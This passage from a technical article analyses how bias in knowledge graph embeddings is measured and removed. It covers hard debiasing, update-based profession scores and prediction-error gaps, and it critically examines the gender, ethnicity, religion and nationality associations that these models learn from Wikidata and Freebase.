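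Suppose the gender direction is d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "nurse" is at (0.5, 0.3, 0.8). The projection of "nurse" onto d is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54, so hard debiasing subtracts 0.54 × d, or (0.324, 0.432, 0). Suppose also that a woman and a man differ only along d. Adding the occupation relation puts her at (0.5, 0.5, 0.9) and him at (−0.1, −0.3, 0.9).

| λ | Vector for "nurse" | Projection | Woman's score | Man's score |
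|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.8) | 0.54 | 1.12 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | (0.338, 0.084, 0.8) | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 1 | (0.176, −0.132, 0.8) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The scores become equal because these two people differ only in gender. Suppose the third coordinate reflects having attended a nursing school, and the man's value is 0.4 instead of 0.9. After hard debiasing, the woman scores 0.74 and the man scores 0.34. If most people with nursing-school records are women, the model will still favour women for nursing.

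Bourli measured the loss in accuracy from debiasing on the 40 occupations with the strongest gender bias, and on the 20 with the strongest bias for each other attribute. The metric is hits@10 for gender and hits@5 for the rest.

| Attribute | TransE: before | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | TransH: before | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Religion | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
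| Nationality | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Ethnicity | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Bourli called the loss of accuracy small. It mostly is for TransH, but TransE lost eight points on religion and five each on gender and ethnicity. Bolukbasi and colleagues' word vectors lost at most 0.4 points on standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks test word similarity and analogies, where an occupation's gender hardly matters, whereas a link prediction model can gain accuracy from any informative attribute. Some of the lost accuracy also came from legitimate associations, because Bourli subtracted the religion direction from all occupations, including "pope" and "rabbi", which are tied to a religion by definition.

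After hard debiasing, every average projection in the thesis was 0.0. The formula guarantees these zeros, so they can't show whether the bias is gone. The predictions are a more independent check. The favoured group filled at least its expected share of the top ten for fewer occupations when λ was 0.5, and for fewer still when it was 0.8.

### Bias that survives the subtraction

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether gender bias remains in word vectors after subtraction. From Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiased vectors, they selected the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender before debiasing, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm then split the 1,000 words into two groups without using gender labels. The groups matched the original leanings of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing and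 about 50% expected by chance.

They also trained a probe on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the original gender leaning of 88.9% of them, down from 98.3% before debiasing. In the association test, male and female names still differed in their links to career and family words. A second method, which trains word vectors to confine gender to one coordinate, did no better overall. Its clusters matched the words' original leaning 85.6% of the time, but the probe recovered that leaning for 96.5% of the words.

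Gonen and Goldberg explain that subtraction barely changes the similarities between most pairs of words. "Nurse" moves away from explicitly female words but stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A hiring program trained on such vectors could still learn to prefer the cluster of words associated with men.

The same should be true of graphs. Hard debiasing changes the dot product of two occupations, o and q, by (o · d)(q · d). The thesis's average projection for female occupations in TransE is 0.14, so the dot product of two occupations with that projection changes by about 0.02, which is tiny for vectors of length 1. The change is large only for extreme pairs such as softball player and netballer, whose projections of 0.53 and 0.52 give a change of 0.28.

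Bourli's clustering results are consistent with this finding but don't replicate it. She sorted the FB13 occupations into six clusters and compared the balance of groups in each cluster with the balance in the data. Debiasing brought the clusters closer to the balance in the data, but many remained lopsided, and she suggested that clustering might need a stronger or different method. The experiment covered religion, nationality and ethnicity, not gender. It also used λ = 0.8, which leaves a fifth of each projection in place, so the remaining imbalance could come from that fifth instead of from information elsewhere in the vectors. A probe trained on fully debiased occupation vectors could distinguish these explanations, but the thesis doesn't include one.

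## Measuring bias by shifting a person's vector

Fisher and colleagues wanted a measure of bias that uses the model's own score function. In 2019 they tried the simplest one, comparing a man's scores with a woman's, on two married couples. The results were poor, so they designed a more complicated measure.

### Comparing real men and women

For each profession in Wikidata, they subtracted Michelle Obama's score from Barack Obama's. A high result marks the profession as male and a very negative one marks it as female. They did the same with Donald and Melania Trump. The table shows a few of the 20 professions that came out as most male and most female for each couple.

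| Couple | Listed as | Profession | Size of score difference | Men in Wikidata | Women in Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | male | zoologist | 8.10 | 5,355 | 754 |
| Obama | male | ballet dancer | 4.71 | 1,126 | 1,738 |
| Obama | female | lawyer | 8.66 | 55,205 | 5,691 |
| Obama | female | military commander | 6.02 | 1,077 | 0 |
| Trump | male | business executive | 5.85 | 3,466 | 539 |
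| Trump | female | partisan | 10.63 | 1,316 | 178 |
| Trump | female | auxiliary bishop | 7.00 | 57 | 0 |

Men outnumber women in all 20 of the Obamas' "female" professions. The general surplus of men in Wikidata could explain some of this, but it doesn't explain why "lawyer", which is only 9% female, tops the list or why "military commander" appears further down. The lists also differ between the two couples. The male lists share three professions (zoologist, entomologist and ornithologist), and the female lists share only "editor".

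Fisher and colleagues concluded that one person's scores are noisy and depend heavily on which triples that person appears in. The formula shows why. If r is the "profession" relation and p is a profession, the difference in the dot-product form of TransE is

(Barack + r) · p − (Michelle + r) · p = (Barack − Michelle) · p

The relation cancels, which leaves the profession's position along the line between these two people. That line reflects every difference between them in the graph, such as offices held, not just gender.

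Averaging over thousands of men and women would remove most of these personal quirks, but not the differences in the jobs that men and women hold. Suppose a model has memorized the graph and gives 10 points to a person's recorded profession and 0 to all others. If 1,000 of 10,000 men are military commanders and none of 10,000 women are, men average 1 point for "military commander" and women average 0. The profession looks male, although gender has no influence on anyone's score. The difference in averages is just ten times the gap that Bourli calculated directly from the data.

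Fisher and colleagues rejected averaging for this reason. They wanted to know whether a model would rate a profession as more likely for someone purely because of their gender. Leaving military commanders out of the averages wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the remaining men would probably still have more military ranks and battles in their records, and a model can reasonably use those facts.

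### One step towards "male"

Their solution slightly changes one person's vector, so that the versions before and after the change share the rest of that person's history. For gender, it works as follows.

1. Take a person's trained vector h and compute m, the score of (person, gender, male) minus the score of (person, gender, female).
2. Find the gradient of m, which is the direction in which a small change to h raises m fastest, and move h a little in that direction: h′ = h + α ∂m/∂h, with α = 0.01.
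3. For each profession, subtract the person's old score from the new one. A positive change means that the profession became more plausible as the person became "more male".
4. Repeat this for everyone in the graph and average the changes for each profession.

The average is the profession's update-based score. Swapping "male" and "female" in step 1 gives the female ranking. The vectors for professions and relations stay fixed, and the model doesn't need retraining. The rankings were much more plausible than the couples' lists, with "military commander" near the top for men and "nurse" near the top for women.

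The step is well justified because it imitates the immediate effect of training the model on one more fact about a person's gender. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings*, object that the step comes after training has finished, which may not happen in practice. They instead estimate the effect of changing a person's recorded gender and retraining the whole model.

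### Why the score is a projection

For the dot-product form of TransE, the four steps reduce to a single multiplication. Let u be the vector for "male" minus the vector for "female". (This is Bourli's gender direction reversed and not scaled to length 1.) The score difference in step 1 is then

m = (h + r_gender) · male − (h + r_gender) · female = (h + r_gender) · u

Its gradient with respect to h is u, whatever h is. Everyone moves by the same amount, αu, and the score of profession p changes by

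(h + αu + r) · p − (h + r) · p = α(u · p)

The formula no longer contains the person's vector, so the change is the same for Barack Obama, Michelle Obama and everyone else. Averaging over all the people in the graph therefore gives the same value. The update-based score is the profession's projection on the gender direction, multiplied by a constant.

Fisher and colleagues say in a footnote that the TransE result doesn't depend on α because the score function is linear. That is true of the ranking, but the scores double if α doubles. Dividing a published score by 0.01 recovers u · p. "Military commander" has a score of 0.128, so its product with the gender direction is 12.8. Its product with the line from Michelle to Barack Obama is −6.02, so a single couple can be far from the general pattern.

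The derivation requires the dot product, which Fisher and colleagues say they used, and the published numbers fit that. There is some reason for doubt because they trained their models with the software library described in *PyTorch-BigGraph* (Lerer, Wu and colleagues, 2019), and *PyTorch-BigGraph* pairs TransE with cosine similarity. Cosine similarity divides by the length of h + r, which would make the change differ from person to person. But cosines lie between −1 and 1, so two of them can't differ by more than 2, and the Obamas' scores differ by more than 8.

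Averaging over everyone can make the score look more precise than it is, because a single person would give the same answer. The uncertainty comes from the vectors for "male", "female" and the profession, which would differ somewhat if the model were retrained from different random starting values. This uncertainty should be larger for ethnicity than for gender, because far fewer people have a recorded ethnicity. The Wikidata extract had 16,280 people labelled African American and 1,588 labelled Jewish, and only their labels directly train those two vectors. Fisher and colleagues didn't report how much the scores vary between training runs.

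A projection on u also doesn't fully isolate gender. Each training step on a man's gender triple moves "male" towards that man's vector, and steps on women's triples can move it away from theirs. The direction u therefore reflects some of the average difference between men and women in the graph, including the difference in their jobs. If a large share of the men are footballers, a step towards "male" may also be a small step towards being a footballer. This is a milder form of the problem that Fisher and colleagues had found with averages. The score is still meaningful, because the model applies the same shift whenever it is trained on the fact that someone is a man, but it doesn't separate out the part of the shift that comes from gender alone.

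### DistMult and ComplEx

Each of the products that DistMult adds up contains one number from the person's vector, so doubling h doubles the score. This makes DistMult linear in h, like the dot-product form of TransE, and the person disappears again. If k runs over the positions in the vectors, the change in a profession's score is

α Σ (r_gender)ₖ (r)ₖ uₖ pₖ

The same holds for ComplEx. Trouillon and colleagues rewrote its score in real numbers as four sums, each containing either the real or the imaginary part of the person's vector exactly once. The formula for the change has some sign flips on the imaginary parts, but it still doesn't contain h.

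This measure includes the relation vectors, so it avoids a mistake that a plain projection can make with these models. A position in the vectors counts only if the model uses it to predict both gender and profession. If the vector for the "gender" relation is close to zero at some position, a difference between "male" and "female" there has almost no effect on the score.

Because h is missing from the score, researchers also learn less from applying it to different groups of people. In *Diversity matters*, Das, Guda and colleagues (2023) trained one set of vectors on people from 13 countries and regions, then computed the scores separately for each. With ComplEx, "farmer" must get the same score whether they average over Kenyans or Germans, so any difference between the two countries' rankings must come from which occupations are on each list.

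### When the person matters

The distance form of TransE behaves differently. *Theseus in the Graph* (2026) gives two versions, one that adds up the absolute differences at each position and one that uses ordinary straight-line distance. Du and colleagues use the square of the straight-line distance, which is easier to analyse. They note that the change in a person's score then depends on the residual, h + r − p, which is the gap between the person's vector after the relation vector is added and the profession's vector.

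If the score is minus the squared distance, step 2 moves everyone by 2αu. The score of profession p then changes by

4αu · (p − h − r) − 4α²‖u‖²

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. For example, suppose "male" is at (0.7, 0.3) and "female" is at (−0.3, −0.2), so u is (1, 0.5). "Banker" is at (0.6, 0.4) and "nurse" is at (−0.5, 0.6). Adding the "profession" relation puts one person, Ann, at (0.3, 0.3) and another, Ben, at (1, 0). With α = 0.01, the scores change as follows.

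| Score function | Person | Change for banker | Change for nurse | Banker minus nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Ann | +0.0080 | −0.0020 | 0.0100 |
| Dot product | Ben | +0.0080 | −0.0020 | 0.0100 |
| Squared distance | Ann | +0.0135 | −0.0265 | 0.0400 |
| Squared distance | Ben | −0.0085 | −0.0485 | 0.0400 |

With the dot product, Ann and Ben get identical results. With squared distance, the score for "banker" rises for Ann but falls for Ben, because he is already further along the gender direction than "banker" and the step moves him further from "banker". Both professions would look female if we measured the bias using Ben alone.

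Even so, "banker" gains 0.04 relative to "nurse" for both of them, because the person cancels out of comparisons between professions, as with Bourli's projection. Averaging over the same people for each profession therefore gives the same ranking as u · p. Du and colleagues argue that the residual suits TransE better than a plain projection. The choice doesn't affect this ranking, but it can matter in their own work, where they average each profession over only the people who hold it.

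The cancellation fails for distances that aren't squared, such as the sum of absolute differences, which Das and colleagues used for TransE. With this distance, the step moves a person by 2α at each position where that person (after adding the gender relation) lies between "female" and "male", and otherwise not at all. Where the person moves, a profession's score rises by 2α if the profession lies ahead and falls by 2α if it lies behind, regardless of how far. Two people can therefore produce different rankings, and the average depends on which people are included.

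### The claim that it suits any score function

Fisher and colleagues say that their approach applies to any score function, and Das and colleagues later called it "the most generalized one". They are right about the procedure, since anyone can carry out the four steps on any score function that has a gradient, but the meaning of the result depends on the function.

| Score function | Does the change depend on the person? | What the average ranks professions by |
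|---|---|---|
| TransE, dot product | No | Projection on the gender direction |
| DistMult and ComplEx | No | Projection weighted by the two relations |
| TransE, squared distance | Yes, but equally for all professions | Projection on the gender direction |
| TransE, other distances | Yes | An average that depends on who is included |

The 2019 experiments are weak evidence for the general claim because they covered only dot-product TransE and ComplEx, which are both linear in the person's vector. With a non-linear scoring function, the size of the step can also change the ranking. Fisher and colleagues therefore recommend keeping α small, so that the moved vector stays close to those of real people.

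The size of a score is harder to interpret than its rank. It grows with the length of the vectors as well as with α. In *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs*, Keidar, Zhong and colleagues (2021) found very different sizes in different models. They call the measure translational likelihood and treat scores closer to zero as fairer.

Zero isn't a reliable neutral point, though, because a step can add the same amount to every profession's score, leaving their order unchanged. In Keidar and colleagues' comparison of English and Hindi speakers with ComplEx, even the most "English" profession, make-up artist, had a negative score of −0.0021. The most "Hindi" one, theatrical producer, had a score of 0.0046. Read literally, every profession in the data is associated with Hindi. It makes more sense to compare each profession with the average profession, but nobody has established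 how large a difference has to be before it matters. Kraft and Usbeck complain that measures of bias in graph embeddings generally lack such guidelines, which makes it hard to tell weak bias from random variation.

### Comparing two values at a time

Step 1 needs two values, such as "male" and "female" or "Catholic" and "Muslim". Gender has more than two values in Wikidata, and nationality has hundreds. A score compares only the two values chosen, so it can easily mislead. Suppose the vector for "lawyer" has a dot product of 5 with "Catholic", 2 with "Muslim" and 7 with "Jewish". The score for "lawyer" is then biased toward "Catholic" when compared with "Muslim" (5 − 2 = 3), but away from "Catholic" when compared with "Jewish" (5 − 7 = −2).

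Fisher and colleagues suggest comparing one value with all the others by replacing the second score in step 1 with the average score of the other values. They warn that the result depends heavily on which values go into the average and how much weight the rare ones get. In the example, the simple average of the "Muslim" and "Jewish" scores is 4.5, so "lawyer" still leans Catholic by 0.5. If the graph had nine times as many Jews as Muslims and the average were weighted to match, the average would be 6.5 and "lawyer" would lean away from Catholic by 1.5.

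For the linear score functions, a simpler solution is to publish one number per value for each profession. Each pairwise score is the difference between two of these numbers, so readers could work out every comparison themselves. In the example, 5, 2 and 7 give the scores for all three pairs. The noisy vectors of rare values would still be a problem.

Keidar and colleagues shift the person's vector towards one value at a time and average the results. Their formula, as printed, averages positive and negative changes in score, so opposite effects cancel. If a shift towards "male" adds 0.01 to the score for "banker" and a shift towards "female" subtracts 0.01, the average is zero, the same as for a profession with no connection to gender. Averaging the absolute changes would avoid this.

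People can also have several values of an attribute, or none. Marie Curie was a citizen of both France and Poland, so shifting her vector from "Poland" to "France" would make a true fact about her less plausible. Fisher and colleagues add that giving people a fixed label for something like gender is itself questionable, but that any measure will inherit this problem from the graph.

Du and colleagues hope that later studies will cover people's intersecting identities. The update-based score can't do this when the score function is linear, because the effect of moving someone towards both "female" and "African American" is always the sum of the two separate effects. It therefore couldn't represent a stereotype that applied to Black women but not to Black men or white women.

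## Professions associated with gender, ethnicity, religion and nationality

In 2019, Fisher and colleagues used the update-based score to rank professions for four pairs of values: male and female, Jewish and African American, Catholic and Muslim, and British and American. They trained TransE on Wikidata and FB3M. They trained ComplEx only on FB3M, because training it on all of Wikidata would have taken too much computation, and they published its results only for gender. Each of the 18 lists contains the 20 professions with the highest scores in one direction, excluding those with fewer than 20 recorded holders. The lists also give the number of people in each of the two groups who hold each profession.

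The two columns of counts are visibly swapped in at least three lists. The TransE list of female professions in FB3M has 20 female nurses and 185 male ones, while the ComplEx list for the same graph has 185 female and 20 male. The FB3M list of Jewish professions has no Jewish rabbis and 32 African American ones, and the Wikidata list of British professions has 5 British barristers and 260 American ones. The counts quoted below from these lists are in the corrected order.

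### Gender

The Wikidata lists include both ordinary jobs and roles that belong to one gender by definition. "Banker" is the third most male profession and "engineer" the fifth, while "homekeeper" is the seventh most female and "nurse" the eleventh.

| Profession | Listed as | Score | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baritone | male | 0.132 | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| banker | male | 0.121 | 6,664 | 280 | 4.0% |
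| engineer | male | 0.103 | 27,333 | 1,124 | 3.9% |
| count (the title) | male | 0.095 | 102 | 13 | 11.3% |
| military leader | male | 0.093 | 5,029 | 33 | 0.7% |
| priest | male | 0.089 | 21,781 | 270 | 1.2% |
| nun | female | 0.174 | 8 | 1,754 | 99.5% |
| homekeeper | female | 0.120 | 1 | 322 | 99.7% |
| activist | female | 0.110 | 1,344 | 2,102 | 61.0% |
| nurse | female | 0.108 | 212 | 1,896 | 89.9% |

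Fisher and colleagues describe the correlation between counts and scores as strong, but they give no coefficient, and readers can't calculate one from only the two ends of a ranking. Within the lists, counts and scores match loosely. In the male list, "count" ranks above "military leader" despite a much higher share of women. In the female list, "activist" ranks narrowly above "nurse" despite a much lower share. "Auxiliary bishop", with 57 men and no women, isn't in the male top 20.

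In the paper's example, "banker" outranks "priest", although there are more male priests and fewer female ones. According to the paper, the links between facts in a graph make the reason hard to diagnose. The ranking may be partly due to both professions being close to all-male. With these shares, the first training step in the earlier example of skewed counts, where 70% of the people in the graph were men, would move "banker" towards men by 0.42 times the step size and "priest" by 0.46 times. Other influences could easily outweigh such a small difference.

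A profession's score depends partly on the length of its vector, since longer vectors get larger scores. It also depends on how much gender helps the model predict the profession. A priest's record may also include a religion, a religious order or a diocese, and any of these predicts "priest" better than gender does. If bankers' records contain fewer such clues, gender will matter more in predicting "banker". Fisher and colleagues didn't publish the vector lengths or test either explanation.

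On FB3M, TransE and ComplEx share 12 of the 20 professions most associated with women, including nurse, socialite, fashion model and ballet dancer, but only four of the 20 most associated with men: baseball umpire, trombonist, Mafioso and statistician. The likely reason is that men dominate so many professions in Freebase that dozens have similar scores and could fall in the top 20. For TransE, the male scores fall only from 0.120 to 0.095 between first and twentieth place, while the female scores fall from 0.091 to 0.040.

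Nurse, fashion model and prostitute are in the female top 20 in all three sets of results. No profession is in all three male lists, and neither banker nor engineer is in either male list for FB3M. Some of this inconsistency arises because the two graphs use different sets of professions. But the evidence that these models associate nursing with women is stronger than the evidence that they associate banking with men.

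### Ethnicity

Fisher and colleagues compared people labelled Jewish with people labelled African American. In Wikidata, "rabbi", "entrepreneur" and "economist" are among the professions most associated with being Jewish, while those most associated with being African American are mainly in sport and music. The researchers single out "economist" and "entrepreneur" as potentially harmful stereotypes.

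They also cite "publisher", which ranks as Jewish although 18 of its holders are African American and 16 are Jewish, as a sign that the score can find biases that a simple count would miss. But Wikidata had about ten times as many people labelled African American as Jewish (16,280 against 1,588). Publishers make up about 1% of the Jewish group and 0.1% of the African American group, so a simple comparison of rates would also class the profession as Jewish. The example is not unusual, since African Americans outnumber Jews in 14 of the 20 professions ranked as Jewish.

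| Profession | Listed as | Score | Jewish holders | African American holders | Per 1,000 Jews | Per 1,000 African Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbi | Jewish | 0.206 | 71 | 5 | 44.7 | 0.3 |
| publisher | Jewish | 0.122 | 16 | 18 | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| entrepreneur | Jewish | 0.108 | 50 | 66 | 31.5 | 4.1 |
| economist | Jewish | 0.104 | 27 | 15 | 17.0 | 0.9 |
| restaurateur | Jewish | 0.089 | 1 | 21 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
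| American football player | African American | 0.180 | 1 | 1,661 | 0.6 | 102.0 |
| pornographic actor | African American | 0.103 | 9 | 61 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| academic | African American | 0.098 | 6 | 51 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

The rates agree with the lists for 37 of the 40 professions. The exceptions are "restaurateur", "pornographic actor" and "academic". These would have been better examples than "publisher" of scores that don't match the data, but they are also the least reliable, because each is based on fewer than ten Jewish people, and "restaurateur" on only one.

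The comparison also mixes ethnicity with nationality. Nearly all people labelled African American are American, while people labelled Jewish come from many countries. Four of the 20 "African American" professions (Canadian football player, dancer, civil rights advocate and pornographic actor) are also among the 20 most American ones when Americans are compared with Britons. A step from "Jewish" towards "African American" is therefore probably also a step towards "American", which could explain why "pornographic actor" has a high score despite the rates. Comparing two American groups would reduce the problem, but Wikidata seldom records an ethnicity for white Americans, so one obvious comparison group is mostly missing.

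In FB3M, the three professions most associated with Jewish ethnicity are rabbi (0.098), banker (0.081) and economist (0.066). "Banker" matches an old antisemitic stereotype, and its ranking is based on 27 Jewish bankers and two African American ones. Fisher and colleagues don't give the sizes of the two groups in FB3M, so the share of each group who are bankers is unknown. The ethnicity labels are also incomplete. FB3M has 185 rabbis with a recorded gender but only 32 with a recorded Jewish ethnicity, so the 27 bankers may not be representative of all the Jewish bankers in the graph.

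### Religion

Most of the professions most strongly associated with religion in Wikidata are religious roles. Of the 20 most associated with Catholicism, 14 are for clergy or members of religious orders, led by "Catholic priest" (score 0.361; held by 26,860 Catholics and no Muslims). Of the 20 most associated with Islam, 12 are for religious leaders, scholars, judges or mystics, led by "muhaddith", a scholar of the sayings attributed to Muhammad (score 0.240; held by 284 Muslims and no Catholics).

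The Catholic list also includes editor, literary historian, medievalist and classical philologist. This may be because the training data contains 26,860 priests, so the "Catholic" vector partly represents the clergy. Scholars whose records resemble those of priests, for example because they attended a Catholic university, would then also score higher for "Catholic".

"Terrorist" ranks nineteenth among the professions most associated with Islam, with a score of 0.066. Wikidata listed 37 Muslims and one Catholic as terrorists. In FB3M, the profession most associated with Islam is "warlord" (0.097), with 21 Muslims and no Catholics, just above the minimum of 20 holders.

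The model has learned a real imbalance in the data, but that imbalance depends on whom editors classified as terrorists and whose religion they recorded. Kraft and Usbeck use the choice between "terrorist" and "protestor" as an example of how political and religious views can enter a graph's categories. If editors also record religion more often for Muslim militants than for Catholic ones, the ratio of 37 to 1 will exaggerate the difference. A fact-checking program that used these vectors would be more likely to accept the claim that someone is a terrorist if the graph listed that person as Muslim.

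Few of the top professions in FB3M are religious offices. The Catholic list includes "priest" and "cardinal", but the Islamic list has none. The Islamic list includes scientist, rapper, engineer and singer, and Catholics outnumber Muslims in 14 of its 20 professions. The most extreme case is "pundit", with 3 Muslims and 35 Catholics. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the religious groups in either graph, so readers can't tell whether these professions are proportionally more common among Muslims. "Editor" is the third most Catholic profession in Wikidata but ranks as Islamic in FB3M.

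### Nationality

Wikidata had about 390,000 Americans and 131,000 Britons. Fisher and colleagues note that the counts in the British list are more balanced than elsewhere and correlate less strongly with the scores, which they attribute to the larger number of Americans.

Dividing by the group sizes removes most of the mismatch. For example, "guitarist" ranks as British although Wikidata has 4,049 American guitarists and only 1,646 British ones. The rates match the ranking, with 12.6 guitarists per 1,000 Britons and 10.4 per 1,000 Americans. As with ethnicity, the rates agree with the lists for 37 of the 40 professions. The exceptions are "scientist" and "agronomist", which rank as British, and "urban planner", which ranks as American. "Scientist" is the clearest exception, with 1.3 per 1,000 Britons and 2.3 per 1,000 Americans.

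Many entries reflect national institutions and sports. The British lists include life peer, barrister, solicitor, rugby union player and cricketer, and the American ones include sheriff, baseball manager, basketball coach and televangelist. The scores are lower than those for religion. The highest in Wikidata are 0.100 for British ("civil servant") and 0.132 for American ("professional wrestler"). The lower scores may reflect how much the two countries have in common, although differences in vector length could also contribute.

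### Definition, history and stereotype

A profession can have a high score for several reasons. Nuns are female by definition. "Suffragette" is associated with women because of a political movement at a particular time, and prelates are almost entirely male because churches excluded women. Nothing in the meaning of "banker" requires a man. The table sorts some of the listed professions by the most plausible source of the association.

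| Attribute | Definition | History or institutional rules | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | nun, princess, abbess | suffragette, prelate, military commander | banker, engineer, nurse, homekeeper |
| Ethnicity | rabbi (through religion) | civil rights advocate | banker, economist, entrepreneur |
| Religion | Catholic priest, imam | Holy Roman Emperor | terrorist, warlord |
| Nationality | life peer | colonial administrator, abolitionist | pornographic actor |

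The scores don't separate these sources. "Suffragette" scores 0.126 and "homekeeper" 0.120, while "nurse" (0.108) scores higher than "abbess" (0.103). Some professions are also hard to assign to one source. Fisher and colleagues say that "baritone" is potentially male by definition, but the word refers to a vocal range. "Priest" is male by rule in the Catholic Church but open to women in some other churches, as the 270 female priests in Wikidata suggest.

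Distinguishing history from stereotype is even harder, because it depends on how someone uses the association. A record of mostly male bankers, like the list of US presidents, may be accurate history, but scoring a living woman lower for "banker" because of it applies a stereotype to her. Asking which associations are acceptable in a particular prediction therefore makes more sense than looking for a fixed list of biased professions. Fisher and colleagues similarly decline to specify which professions may vary with gender or religion, since the answer depends on the user and the application.

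They also had no independent test of which associations are stereotypes. Kraft and Usbeck criticise most work on graph embeddings for treating a measure as valid when its results fit stereotypes that researchers already recognise. Readers of lists like these can easily notice "economist" and overlook "theater director", which has a higher Jewish score (0.190 against 0.104) but doesn't fit such a familiar prejudice.

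### What a top-20 list can show

Fisher and colleagues report no significance tests, and each list appears to come from a single training run, so a profession could reach the top 20 by chance. Comparing the lists with the rates partly makes up for this. If the Wikidata scores for ethnicity were pure noise, about 20 of the 40 professions would lean in the direction that the rates predict, but 37 do. The same is true of nationality. The lists as a whole clearly reflect the data, but this doesn't establish that any single profession belongs on them or that its rank is correct.

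Repeated training would help to answer that. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) trained seven types of model five times each, changing only the random seeds, which determine the starting vectors and the false triples, among other things. They then compared the ten highest-ranked answers to each incomplete triple. TransE was the most stable, with two runs sharing nearly eight of the ten answers on average. But for 16% of the incomplete triples in FB15k-237, at most five answers were in the top ten in all five runs. The MRR of TransE on that dataset varied by only about 0.001, so rankings can change between runs even when accuracy barely does.

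Méroué and colleagues studied ordinary predictions, not bias scores, on much smaller graphs. If the profession rankings varied as much, about four of the 20 entries in a TransE list would change between runs. The gender lists for Wikidata are probably more stable than that and the ethnicity lists less stable, especially for professions held by one or two people in one of the groups.

Two experiments would give the lists firmer support. Researchers could train the model on FB3M several times and report the spread of each profession's score. They could also shuffle the ethnicity labels among the people who have one, retrain the model and see how high the scores get by chance. Neither experiment appears in the later bias studies discussed here. Keidar and colleagues suggested a significance test for deciding which relations to flag as biased, but left it to future work.

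### Later evidence on ethnicity, religion and nationality

Few researchers have followed up these results for any attribute except gender. Kraft and Usbeck found in 2022 that every study of embeddings they reviewed used binary gender, and only some added ethnicity, religion or nationality. Das and colleagues grouped people by country in 2023, but they did so to see how gender bias varied. *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* (2025), by Das, Karnam and colleagues, covers gender and age across 21 regions and leaves ethnicity and religion to future work.

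The main recent addition to this research concerns nationality. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) tested graph neural networks, which compute a person's vector from their recorded attributes and the people linked to them. The table lists the pairs of values that researchers have compared in studies of occupation.

| Study | Ethnicity | Religion | Nationality |
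|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues, 2019 | Jewish, African American | Catholic, Muslim | British, American |
| Bourli, 2021 | African American, German | Catholic, Jewish | American, British |
| Keidar and colleagues, 2021 | none | none | English, American |
| Sasaki, 2025 | none | none | Western, non-Western |

No pair in the table includes Hindus, Buddhists or Protestants, and no ethnicity pair includes an Asian group. Three of the four nationality comparisons are between Britain or England and the United States, two rich, mostly English-speaking countries. These comparisons are convenient because both countries have many Wikidata entries, but they provide little evidence of how a model treats people from countries that Wikidata covers poorly.

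Mehrabi and colleagues found related evidence on religion in ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, according to Kraft and Usbeck. Mehrabi's team turned the graph's triples into sentences and used classifiers to rate them as positive, neutral or negative. Several entities related to Islam were rated negative, while results for Christian and Hindu entities were more mixed. The study measured the tone of the graph's statements rather than associations in embeddings, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the link between Islam and "terrorist" in the Wikidata vectors.

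Sasaki's models sorted people into two categories of occupation, one for politics, government, education and academia and the other for arts and entertainment. In YAGO, a graph that draws on Wikipedia and related sources, 48.6% of the labelled Westerners and 46.5% of the labelled non-Westerners were in the first category. The difference was about two percentage points in the data but 24.4 points in a standard model's predictions. The model was wrong about 30% of the time, and its errors could produce such a large gap by raising the share for one group while lowering it for the other. Sasaki reports only the size of the gap, so it isn't clear whether the model assigned Westerners or non-Westerners to the first category more often.

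For DBpedia, the gap was 12.5 points in the data and 10.0 in the predictions. This result is less informative because the model was right only 54.9% of the time, while guessing "politics or academia" for everyone would have been right for about 61% of the labelled people.

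## Prediction errors, changed gender and the facts behind the bias

Profession rankings show which jobs a model associates with women. Du and colleagues instead built a measure from the difference in how accurately a model predicts women's and men's jobs. They trained TransE on FB5M, using vectors of 200 numbers, and studied occupations that had at least 400 people and included both men and women.

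### The prediction-error gap

If h is a person, r is the "profession" relation and p is the person's profession, the model's error is the squared distance ‖h + r − p‖². The prediction-error gap for an occupation is the average error for the women in it minus the average error for the men. When the gap is positive, the model fits the men better, and Du and colleagues call the occupation biased towards men.

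| Occupation | Gap | Men | Women | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soldier | 0.0865 | 3,110 | 78 | 39.9 |
| engineer | 0.0626 | 3,761 | 113 | 33.3 |
| singer | 0.0146 | 17,260 | 13,155 | 1.3 |
| animator | −0.0170 | 1,342 | 235 | 5.7 |
| model | −0.0311 | 1,595 | 5,876 | 0.27 |
| nurse | −0.0977 | 36 | 466 | 0.08 |

The gap mostly follows the ratio of men to women. The exception is "animator", which leans female although it has almost six men for every woman. The paper doesn't give the average errors themselves, so it's hard to tell whether a gap of 0.0865 is large.

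Unequal numbers of men and women in a profession could produce most of this pattern without any stereotype, because training pulls the profession's vector towards the majority of its holders. Suppose that adding the relation vector puts every male holder at 0.2 along the gender direction and every female holder at −0.2, and that the profession's vector settles at their average. If 90% of the holders are men, that average is 0.16. The squared error is then 0.36² = 0.130 for women and 0.04² = 0.002 for men, a gap of 0.128. With equal numbers of men and women, the gap is zero.

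By this arithmetic, animators should have a clearly positive gap, so something else in the graph must make the female animators easier to fit. Du and colleagues cite this case as a reason to trace bias back to individual facts, but their published detailed examples cover singers and actors and leave the animators' gap unexplained.

### Changing one person's gender

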